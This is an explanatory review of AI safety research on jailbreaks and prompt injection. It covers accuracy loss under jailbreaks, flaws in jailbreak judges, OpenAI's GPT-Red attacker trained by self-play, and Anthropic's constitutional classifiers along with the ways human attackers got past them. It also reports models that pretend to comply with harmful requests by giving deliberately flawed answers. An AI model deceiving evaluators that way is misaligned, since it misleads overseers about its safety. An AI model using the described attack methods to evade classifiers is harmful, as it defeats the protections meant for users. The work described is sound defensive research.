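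The questions came from five multiple-choice science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined adversary would. They did the same for the model without a jailbreak. For three of the benchmarks, the table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and then average accuracy with one. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, WMDP Bio tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and CloningScenarios covers multi-step laboratory problems. The last column shows the relative loss in accuracy, averaged over all five benchmarks.

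| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP Bio | CloningScenarios | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.4% |
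| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

Zhu and colleagues state the mean losses for Haiku 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. The other four losses can be calculated from the accuracy figures.

Much of the improvement comes from better decoding of the disguised questions, which weaker models often fail to understand. In a check of GPQA transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding a question correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku could not.

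More reasoning effort reduced Opus 4.6's mean loss from 11.4% to 7.7%, but the effect differed between benchmarks. On GPQA the loss fell from 17% to 6%. On CloningScenarios it rose from 17% to 25%, even though the jailbroken model improved from 62.7% to 73.2%, because the model without a jailbreak improved more. For misuse, the jailbroken model's accuracy matters more than the loss. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning scored higher on GPQA when jailbroken (87.3%) than Opus 4.5 did without a jailbreak (83.3%). An adversary could therefore get better answers by jailbreaking the stronger model than by asking the weaker one the same harmless-looking questions without a jailbreak.

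Jailbreaking tended to reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall of facts. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

The loss was much larger when the model had to carry out a long task by itself. The team gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks that required searching the web and delegating to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, from a baseline of 58.6%. The result is preliminary because the team adapted these attacks from ones meant for single questions. An adversary who designed a jailbreak for agents might lose less performance.

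### What the newer study overturns

The 2025 finding that more capable models lose no less performance when jailbroken doesn't hold for these Claude models. Both results could still be right for the models they cover. The three Llama models belong to one generation and differ mainly in size, whereas the Claude models span several releases and include one with extended reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues had already found that some attacks barely reduce performance, and the newer results are consistent with that.

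It is still unclear how much accuracy a target model loses when another model writes the jailbreak. In a 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues, PAIR and TAP, a related method, were among the attacks that reduced accuracy the most. Zhu and colleagues tested neither, because none of their 28 jailbreaks needs a language model to construct it. The attacker in the 2025 study was GPT-4o mini, a small model. It was told to change only the text around the question, but the target's accuracy still collapsed. A stronger attacker might preserve the question better. The J2 attackers and DeepSeek-R1 held conversations in ordinary language, with nothing to decode, so their targets may have lost very little accuracy, but nobody measured it.

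Zhu and colleagues also used harmless questions that the models would have answered anyway, so the measured losses reflect the difficulty of processing a jailbreak's extra text and codes. When a request is harmful, a model may also hold back by giving a vague or partial answer, which their test can't detect. Choosing the right option from a list is also easier than writing out a complete procedure. Both differences could make the real loss larger than the measured one.

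An average over 28 jailbreaks overstates the loss of capability for an adversary who picks the best one. The strongest attack in the set got past Anthropic's safeguard classifier at least 92% of the time in a test with 25 harmful prompts, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by only about 2%. Most of the other attacks don't defeat the current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe to release.

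### How judges miscount

Both studies could check answers against an answer key. There is no such key for instructions to do something harmful, so a judge may accept any response that looks detailed and willing.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested whether models would pretend to comply with harmful requests by giving deliberately flawed answers. The researchers let more than 80 models choose between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply. Many often chose to pretend, though GPT-5 almost never did. Because the prompt offered that choice explicitly, the experiment doesn't show how often models fake answers in ordinary use. When the researchers instructed models to write fake answers, the more capable models wrote more convincing ones, and every judge the researchers tried scored some of the fakes as successful jailbreaks.

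*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) gave 154 of the deliberately flawed answers to five judges. Each judge passed between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT, a widely used judge that rates how specific and convincing an answer is, passed the most. In another test, the researchers put the steps of wikiHow procedures in an order that couldn't work, and StrongREJECT still passed 98.5% of the procedures.

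The paper's own judge, SEAV, splits an answer into steps, looks up each one on the web, checks that their order makes sense, and then scores whether someone could follow the whole procedure. It also makes many mistakes, passing 42.2% of the flawed answers with one underlying model and 18.2% with another.

Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to answers that existing datasets label as successful jailbreaks, keeping only those with several ordered steps. It accepted 25 of 51 from JailbreakBench, 53 of 68 from GPTFuzz and all 77 from JailbreakQR. Suppose a study tries an attack once on each of 100 requests and its judge records 80 successes. The rate of valid answers is

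reported rate × precision,

where precision is the share of recorded successes that are real. If precision is 25/51, as in the JailbreakBench sample, 80% becomes 39%. With the GPTFuzz figure it becomes 62%, and with the JailbreakQR figure it stays at 80%.

This correction is too severe when each request gets many attempts and one success is enough. If a request has three recorded successes, each with an independent 49% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is still 87%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses the same correction, therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request.

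Some of SEAV's rejections may be wrong. They disagree with the earlier labels, and all three human annotators had accepted each of the 51 JailbreakBench answers. SEAV also tends to treat a step as false if a web search finds no support for it. This is sensible for common knowledge, but it could reject correct information that is dangerous because it is hard to find.

Judges can also undercount jailbreaks. The judge behind FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real ones. With those error rates, it would report a jailbreak rate of about 39% for a system whose true rate is 50%, and nearly 4% for one whose true rate is 2%. It overstates the rate when the true rate is below about 9% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

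Researchers usually test a judge by how often it matches human judgments, and some judges do well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges on the same human-labelled answers. One of the two datasets contains 330 answers in which GPT-4o mini did not refuse, and people considered only 73 of them successful jailbreaks. A judge that counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported more than four times as many. StrongREJECT matched the human labels on 93.0% of the 330 answers, and JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, matched them on 95.2%.

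Yet the same two methods passed 95.5% and 79.2% of the deliberately flawed answers, probably because human annotators seldom know whether instructions would work either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, annotators scored whether the model complied and ignored whether the content was correct. The study found that automated judges were on average only slightly better than chance, but its annotators saw only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The result therefore applies to difficult cases and excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

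With errors this large, changing the judge can make one attack look better than another. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested only small models, concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

### From a successful attack to useful help

If the judge is reasonably accurate, a high success rate is good evidence that an attack gets past a model's refusals. For some requests, that is a serious failure by itself. Wu and colleagues give the example of requests for chemical weapon synthesis routes, which a model should refuse even if its answer would have been wrong. A developer can use the success rate to fix refusals without knowing whether each answer was correct.

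Estimating real misuse also requires knowing whether the answers are correct and complete enough to act on, and whether they help someone more than an internet search would. Detail is a poor guide to correctness or completeness. In a check by Wu and colleagues, 85.7% of the deliberately flawed answers contained specific quantities, materials or steps, compared with 44.6% of the answers in a human-labelled set that included both successes and failures. A success rate doesn't measure how much more the answers help than a search would, because it has no comparison group.

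A developer could answer part of the first question without human subjects by giving the same tasks to a jailbroken model and to its helpful-only version. The tasks would come from a field where a computer can check the results. Nikolić and colleagues suggest cybersecurity, where a tester can run a program in an isolated system and see whether it works. For this purpose, they ask developers to give researchers access to model versions without refusal training.

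Measuring the help would take a randomised trial. One group would work with a jailbroken model, a second with the helpful-only version, and a third with internet search alone. All three would do a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one, and experts would grade the results without knowing which group had produced them. The gap between the first and third groups is the help the jailbreak provides, and the gap between the first and second is the jailbreak tax in practice. If the second group did no better than the third, even a jailbreak that worked every time would give an adversary little help with that task.

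## OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker trained to harden new models

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model that it had trained on an unusually large scale, using reinforcement learning, to write prompt injections. It used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it had released the week before the announcement. Reinforcement learning requires a reliable verdict on a great many attempts. Prompt injections suit it because they often aim at actions that a program can easily check, such as an AI agent sending a private file to the wrong address, whereas a judge often can't tell whether a harmful answer would work in practice.

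OpenAI trained GPT-Red mainly on prompt injection. The paper *GPT-Red* acknowledges that the model had less training on content-policy jailbreaks, which most of the earlier experiments studied, and on images and multi-turn conversations. Most of the paper's results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon.

### How the attacker and defenders train together

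Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. Developers had taken those attacks from human red teamers, prompted models and real incidents. These collections are limited in size, and a model can learn to recognise their patterns while staying vulnerable to new attacks. OpenAI wanted an attacker that would keep producing new attacks as the defending model improved.

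Its method is self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. Smaller projects had tried this before. *SEAS* (2024), for example, improved an attacker and a target in alternation, and after three rounds the target was reportedly about as secure as GPT-4. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against a varied group of defenders. Each round has six steps:

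1. The training program chooses a task, such as answering a question from search results, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result or the body of an email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send simulated private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the outcome and revises the draft. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time, and the trial runs don't count.
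4. Automatic checks test whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns the attacker nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
6. The program scores both sides, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's reward depends on whether a valid attack achieved its goal. The defender has to resist the attack and also finish its original task, since otherwise it could learn to stay safe by ignoring every email it receives. Let A be 1 if a valid attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let C be 1 if the defender completes its task and 0 if it doesn't. In simplified form, the rewards are

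attacker: A
defender: (1 − A) × C.

These are not exact opposites. An attack that fails but distracts the defender from its task earns neither side anything.

The rewards differ somewhat for other kinds of attack. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker might try to override an instruction never to reveal a PIN. A program can check whether that rule was broken, and the attacker's and defender's rewards are often exact opposites. For jailbreaks, a judge model scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

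### Rejecting invalid attacks

An attacker rewarded only for success can learn to cheat, for example by changing parts of the task that no real outsider could reach. OpenAI therefore lets GPT-Red edit only one tool response or a few files that carry no special authority, and never the user's standing instructions. Some tasks also limit the length of the attack or require it to keep the format of the text it replaces. Programs and judge models enforce these rules.

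Jailbreaks go through two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to translate or rephrase it, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation, which serves much the same purpose as the fidelity score in Jailbreak-Zero.

The filters don't catch everything. The attackers in OpenAI's experiments commonly found ambiguous cases in which a reasonable reply technically broke a rule, and the grading program counted this as a failure by the defender. These successes reflect a fault in the test more than a weakness in the model. OpenAI says that errors and ambiguities in its evaluations sometimes prevent any model from reaching a perfect score.

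The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. It probably cost more than the $200 runs of Burzyński and colleagues mostly because GPT-Red has to work on browsers, email, coding tools and chat, and against targets it has not encountered before.

### Why one defender is too few

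In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Tava measured the same loss of variety in a smaller attacker. To fix this, OpenAI added defenders that resist different attacks, so no single attack works on all of them and the attacker has to look for each one's weakness.

To check that this happened, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that worked on each model against the other eight. If the attacker had found one universal trick, many of the attacks would have transferred. They did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual models.

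The researchers also tried training the attacker against a fixed defender. The resulting attacker did well against that defender but worse against unfamiliar ones, and it was more likely to repeat itself.

Self-play produced a more general skill. In a controlled run with a smaller defender, the attacker's success rate rose as it discovered a strategy, fell as the defender learned to resist, and rose again with the next strategy. Simple attacks appeared before complex ones. The researchers then tested attackers from different stages of the run against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker had kept its old methods as it learned new ones.

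### Prompting compared with training

A developer could avoid an expensive training run by asking a strong model to write attacks. OpenAI's experiments suggest how much less successful those attacks would be, and how much of an attacker's success comes from being able to query the target.

In the first experiment, the attacker was a helpful-only model that received instructions but no training for the role. It made either independent attempts or the same number of sequential ones, seeing the result of each before making the next. The success rate is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt worked. Sequential attempts had a higher success rate, and their lead grew with the number of queries.

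Scale AI's J2 experiment lacked this comparison, so it couldn't separate the effect of learning from that of repeated tries. OpenAI's result shows that feedback can help in ways that extra tries don't. But besides a record of past failures, the attacker could receive verdicts from judge models and the probabilities that the target assigned to each token, which outsiders often can't obtain.

The second experiment replicated a 2025 public competition in which people tried to plant instructions that would mislead AI agents. The researchers removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones for the same scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, with a prompt and a single attempt, roughly matched the human red teamers. It did considerably better when it could query the target before submitting an attack, and GPT-Red did best.

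OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red*, gives the figures for the two ends of this comparison. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and humans in 13%. The scenarios and goals were different from those in GPT-Red's training, so the model was not repeating memorised attacks. However, the 84% reflects both its training and its chance to test drafts on the target. If every scenario offered a 13% chance per try, 13 independent tries would also succeed in

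1 − 0.87^13 ≈ 84%

of them. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so repetition alone would probably achieve less. The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with the same query tool is a better measure of training, and GPT-Red had the higher success rate after equal numbers of queries. It also tended to make more queries, which adds to its advantage when nothing limits them.

In the third experiment, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They could choose the order of the scenarios and use what they learned in one scenario in later ones. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones. The test was small, with three runs per model, but the pattern is plausible because training adds little where a simple attack already works.

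A team at NVIDIA found a similar advantage on a much smaller scale. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes how the team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B, a small model with ordinary refusal training, to attack other models. The trained model succeeded more often than the original model did with equally detailed instructions, including on goals kept out of its training. For those goals, the team counted successes with detection programs not used in training, so the attacker could not have done well merely by learning to satisfy its usual judge.

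Prompting remains useful even with a trained attacker. The GPT-Red researchers found their model "highly controllable" when they gave it a few examples or general guidance on strategy, though they based this on reading its output and report no measurements. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person discovered and asks it to find all the variations. DeepMind did something similar with Gopher in 2022, but GPT-Red is also trained as an attacker and can test each variation itself.

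GPT-Red has also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. GPT-Red had practised on a simulation first, so the test shows that an attack developed in simulation can carry over to the real system. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities.

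### How well GPT-5.6 resists

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI had it write prompt injections and included them in GPT-5.6's training. It then tested the new model in several ways. The table gives each test its own row because the results look inconsistent unless the sets of attacks are kept separate. Each figure is the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
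| Indirect injections that GPT-Red wrote for each target, in the competition's scenarios | no single baseline | under 4% |
| Direct injections written by GPT-Red | no single baseline | 0.05% |
| Stored attacks from one hard class of direct injection | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) | 4.1% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | over 90% (GPT-5) | under 23% |
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | no single baseline | 0%, after a correction for one grading error |

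The third row covers attacks that disguise outside text as the target's own reasoning. *GPT-Red* reports this result as a rise in robustness, the share of attacks that fail, from 5.2% to 95.9%. The fourth row comes from MIT Technology Review.

In a harder test, the researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded one dataset from each area, and all the coding-agent tasks, from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. A substantial minority may still have worked on the hardest set. This is compatible with a failure rate of 0.05% elsewhere, because the researchers chose these attacks for their strength.

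OpenAI says it also tested general abilities and unnecessary refusals and found that neither got worse. Hagendorff and colleagues did not run this check for their added reminder. The check is important for agents, which can't do their work if they distrust every document.

### Problems with comparing old and new models

Stored attacks tend to exaggerate progress. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 attacks on an old model, and the developer keeps the 100 that succeed as a test. The old model fails on nearly all of them because they were chosen for succeeding against it. A new model that was also vulnerable to 100 of the original 1,000, but a different 100, would look far safer on this test without being safer overall. The figures for the hard class and for the strongest attacks could exaggerate progress in this way, and so could the test with human-written attacks, since people wrote them for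 older models.

An attacker that starts afresh against each model avoids the problem, so the first row of the table is more informative than the rest. But that row has a different weakness, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested against GPT-Red. The test scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red's style of attack was not, so another strong attacker with a different style might have found more vulnerabilities.

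The comparisons also can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in many other respects. The controlled self-play experiment is better evidence that training the attacker helps the defender, though it used a smaller defender and covered only direct injections. The researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could query the defender, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defender facing the third kind improved fastest and was the most robust on test sets it hadn't trained on.

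A low failure rate per attempt can still leave considerable risk. In August OpenAI published more exact failure rates on indirect injections for the three versions of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports them as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If attempts were independent, 18 of them would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success against Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at such a rate, a sizable number of attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. An attacker who plants text on a popular web page makes one attempt each time an agent reads it.

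The rate is not the probability of a real breach, because GPT-Red could test its drafts on the target, which few outsiders can do under the same conditions, and OpenAI ran the exercise without the other safeguards that surround its products. The consequences of a breach depend on what the agent is allowed to do. TechRepublic recommends giving agents only the access they need and requiring human approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations.

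### Resistance to jailbreaks

GPT-5.6 became more resistant to prompt injection without a similar gain against jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which documents the August versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, describes a test in which attackers adapt over several turns to obtain harmful help. Both models performed about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI tested them at their lowest reasoning settings, without the product's full safeguards, and calls the results "directional rather than definitive". The results are still what one would expect from training against an attacker with little practice in jailbreaks or long conversations.

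OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's next flagship resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, both in single messages and over several turns. Half of the prompts in the single-message tests came from an attacker that had not supplied training data. The attackers in the longer conversations were also not used in training, and were quite different from those that were. These tests therefore come closer to showing that the resistance is general. OpenAI acknowledges that the single-message comparison with older models again has the selection problem, because the attackers had written those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models.

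### The flywheel claim

OpenAI describes self-play as a "flywheel" for safety. A strong attacker produces better training data, which makes the next model more robust. Training against that model then makes the next attacker stronger. If the cycle continues, defences could keep up as models become more capable, in contrast to the alignment regression that Hagendorff and colleagues fear.

The first half of the cycle has reasonable support. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's precursors to train each major model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The attacker's success rate has fallen with every release tested. Astra continued the trend, with a failure rate of 0.21% against indirect injections, down from 3.77% for Sol. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra, compared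 with 18 against Sol.

It is less certain that better defenders will keep producing better attackers. Attackers did get stronger as their defenders improved in the controlled runs, but those runs covered one type of task within a single training run. A very robust defender may also leave an attacker with too few successes for reinforcement learning to reward. Astra's robustness to direct injections is 99.99%, so an attacker of the present strength would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. Burzyński and colleagues used a curriculum to address this problem. OpenAI's mixed group of defenders may help in a similar way, since the attacker still beats the weaker ones often enough to learn from them. New kinds of task would also give the attacker new weaknesses to exploit.

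A success rate near zero could mean that few weaknesses remain, or that this line of attackers has stopped finding them. OpenAI can tell which is true only by using attackers that work differently. It has begun to do so with the held-out attackers in Astra's jailbreak tests and with an outside evaluation by Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attacks. The published figures for GPT-5.6 came from OpenAI's own framework, and TechRepublic notes that independent tests are still needed to learn how far the figures apply to other systems. Outsiders can't repeat the tests with GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it internal.

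Humans may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, a caveat the paper attaches to its comparison with the competition. The competition's organisers fixed the scenarios in advance, which suits a persistent searcher such as GPT-Red and leaves out the part of red teaming that involves noticing a new way into the system. MIT Technology Review reports that people still find attacks GPT-Red misses, and that GPT-Red is weak at back-and-forth conversations, which human attackers would handle easily.

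OpenAI presents the hard class of attack in the table as a discovery by an early version of GPT-Red. Researchers with no connection to OpenAI found a very similar attack at about the same time, as part of a winning entry in a hackathon OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that its model found it first, and has updated the paper to acknowledge the other work. Whoever was first, a few people with an open model reached the same idea as one of the best-funded attackers in the world, so a developer can't assume that an attack its own system discovers is unknown to outsiders.

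Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that the results look very promising. She still expects human expertise to be very important and would like to know where human testing is most needed. OpenAI could help answer that by publishing the attacks that humans found and GPT-Red missed, much as Perez and colleagues compared Gopher's successes with those of paid humans.

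## Defences trained on model-written jailbreaks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train the target model. A developer can also use model-written attacks to train a separate safeguard classifier. The developer can retrain the classifier quickly and often because doing so leaves the target unchanged. But retraining takes thousands of examples, far more than people can conveniently write.

### Rapid response to one observed jailbreak

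Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through. They wanted to know how well a developer could block a whole family of attacks after finding a single example. Their best method has four steps:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that worked. The experiment assumes that a check can detect harmful answers afterwards, even if it is too slow or costly to run while the target is answering.
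2. A language model receives the jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a version of it for a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 attempts for each family of attack. The researchers call this proliferation.
3. The developer fine-tunes an input classifier on these variants and on ordinary user requests.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold so that it refuses no more harmless requests than before.

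The second step is few-shot prompting with a single example. Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote the variants, has refusal training, so the team had to take extra measures to make it comply. Close variants were a drawback in the attack experiments, but the developer wants them here because the classifier has to learn one family thoroughly.

The test covered three target models and six families of jailbreaks, including PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking. One set of test attacks applied the strategies from the observed examples to new harmful requests. Another set used altered versions of those strategies that were not in the classifier's training data. After one example from each family, the success rate fell by 99.6% on the familiar strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones, which the paper's abstract reports as reductions of more than 240-fold and more than 15-fold.

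The classifier had an example from the family of each altered attack, so these attacks were less unfamiliar than the label "out-of-distribution" suggests. The experiment doesn't show how the classifier would handle an entirely new family. The researchers also chose the alterations in advance, so nobody was trying to get round the retrained classifier. It refused hardly any more harmless requests than before, but its training data included requests from the same collection used to measure this, which the researchers concede probably helped.

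A stronger generating model improved the defence moderately. The attack success rate fell by about 40% between the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) and the strongest (405 billion), though not steadily with each step up in ability. The number of variants mattered more. Across the two test sets, 12% of attacks succeeded when the defence used only repetitions of the observed jailbreak, compared with about 1.3% when it used the full 1,000 attempts to generate variants per family. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably generate more variants before paying for a better generator.

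Peng and colleagues also explain when rapid response is unsuitable. The developer must notice the jailbreak and retrain before adversaries have made much use of it. That can work if misuse takes a long series of exchanges, but it can't if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm.

### From a written constitution to training data

Anthropic wanted a classifier that would work before anyone had observed an attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include high-school chemistry and common medicines. A classifier trained without the allowed categories refuses too many legitimate questions about the subject.

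A helpful-only model writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out refusals. The team multiplies the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The helpful-only model also writes new attacks on the forbidden questions, including attacks that run over several turns, using descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques. This step follows the 2022 work by Perez and colleagues, except that the attacker model gets descriptions instead of sample attacks. The team then adds harmless requests so that the classifier also learns from ordinary use.

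When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new data without collecting real examples. More training data, more ways of transforming it and larger classifiers all improved detection.

### Screening inputs and outputs

One classifier checks the user's input before the target answers. A second checks the answer as the target produces it. After each token, this output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

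Training has to account for the fact that a stop is final. During training, the classifier's prediction at token t is

p = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t),

where s_t is its score at that token and ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. At first each token counts separately, which keeps training stable. By the end only the highest score so far counts. This matches real use, where one high score blocks the rest of the answer even if later scores are low.

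To measure what each layer of defence contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the prompts from a test with human attackers. With refusal training alone, 14% of them succeeded. An input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding a second classifier reduced it to 0.5%. A helpful-only model with no classifiers gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because the attackers had reworded many questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful. Refusal training therefore stopped very few of the attacks that could have worked.

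### What human attackers found

The 2025 paper covers two systems with very different drawbacks. One, a prototype, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that drew answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give. About 183 people took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours in total, the cautious end of an estimate centred on 4,720.

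None of their 113 reports met the standard. Many of the best-scoring reports came from exploiting the grading instead of the classifiers, for instance by getting very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

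The improved version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's web announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that in a test of about 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

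A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. For a week, anyone could try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real adversary would have to find out in a laboratory, and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. These conditions helped the participants, but the result still shows that a classifier that blocks over 95% of a fixed set of attacks can fail against one persistent person.

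### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced many of the remaining failures to the separation between the two classifiers. Some attacks split a forbidden request into parts that looked harmless. Others got the target to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier without access to the question. Two attacks of this sort reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, which is another case of the jailbreak tax.

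The team's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, the team put a cheaper classifier in front that passes only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate one. If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the accurate one costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

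c₁ + f × c₂.

In this system, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%, so the average was roughly 0.43 × c₂. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. A probe is a weighted sum of internal values that the target model already computes as it processes text, so it needs almost no extra computation. Training one is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score an exchange that is still under way. If two answers begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared, harmless opening. The team instead gave most weight to the points where the probe's estimate of harm was highest, and averaged its scores over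 16 tokens so that one stray value would not block an answer.

In use, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares the four systems that people attacked for the 2026 paper. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Compute use is relative to the 2025 design, which the team rebuilt for the comparison.

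| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much computing as running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the version announced in 2025.

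Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust they tested. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and if they occurred independently, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. All three newer systems did better than the old one, but the evidence that the new design is safer is much weaker than the evidence that it needs far less compute.

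Participants in the reward programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They didn't find one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do.

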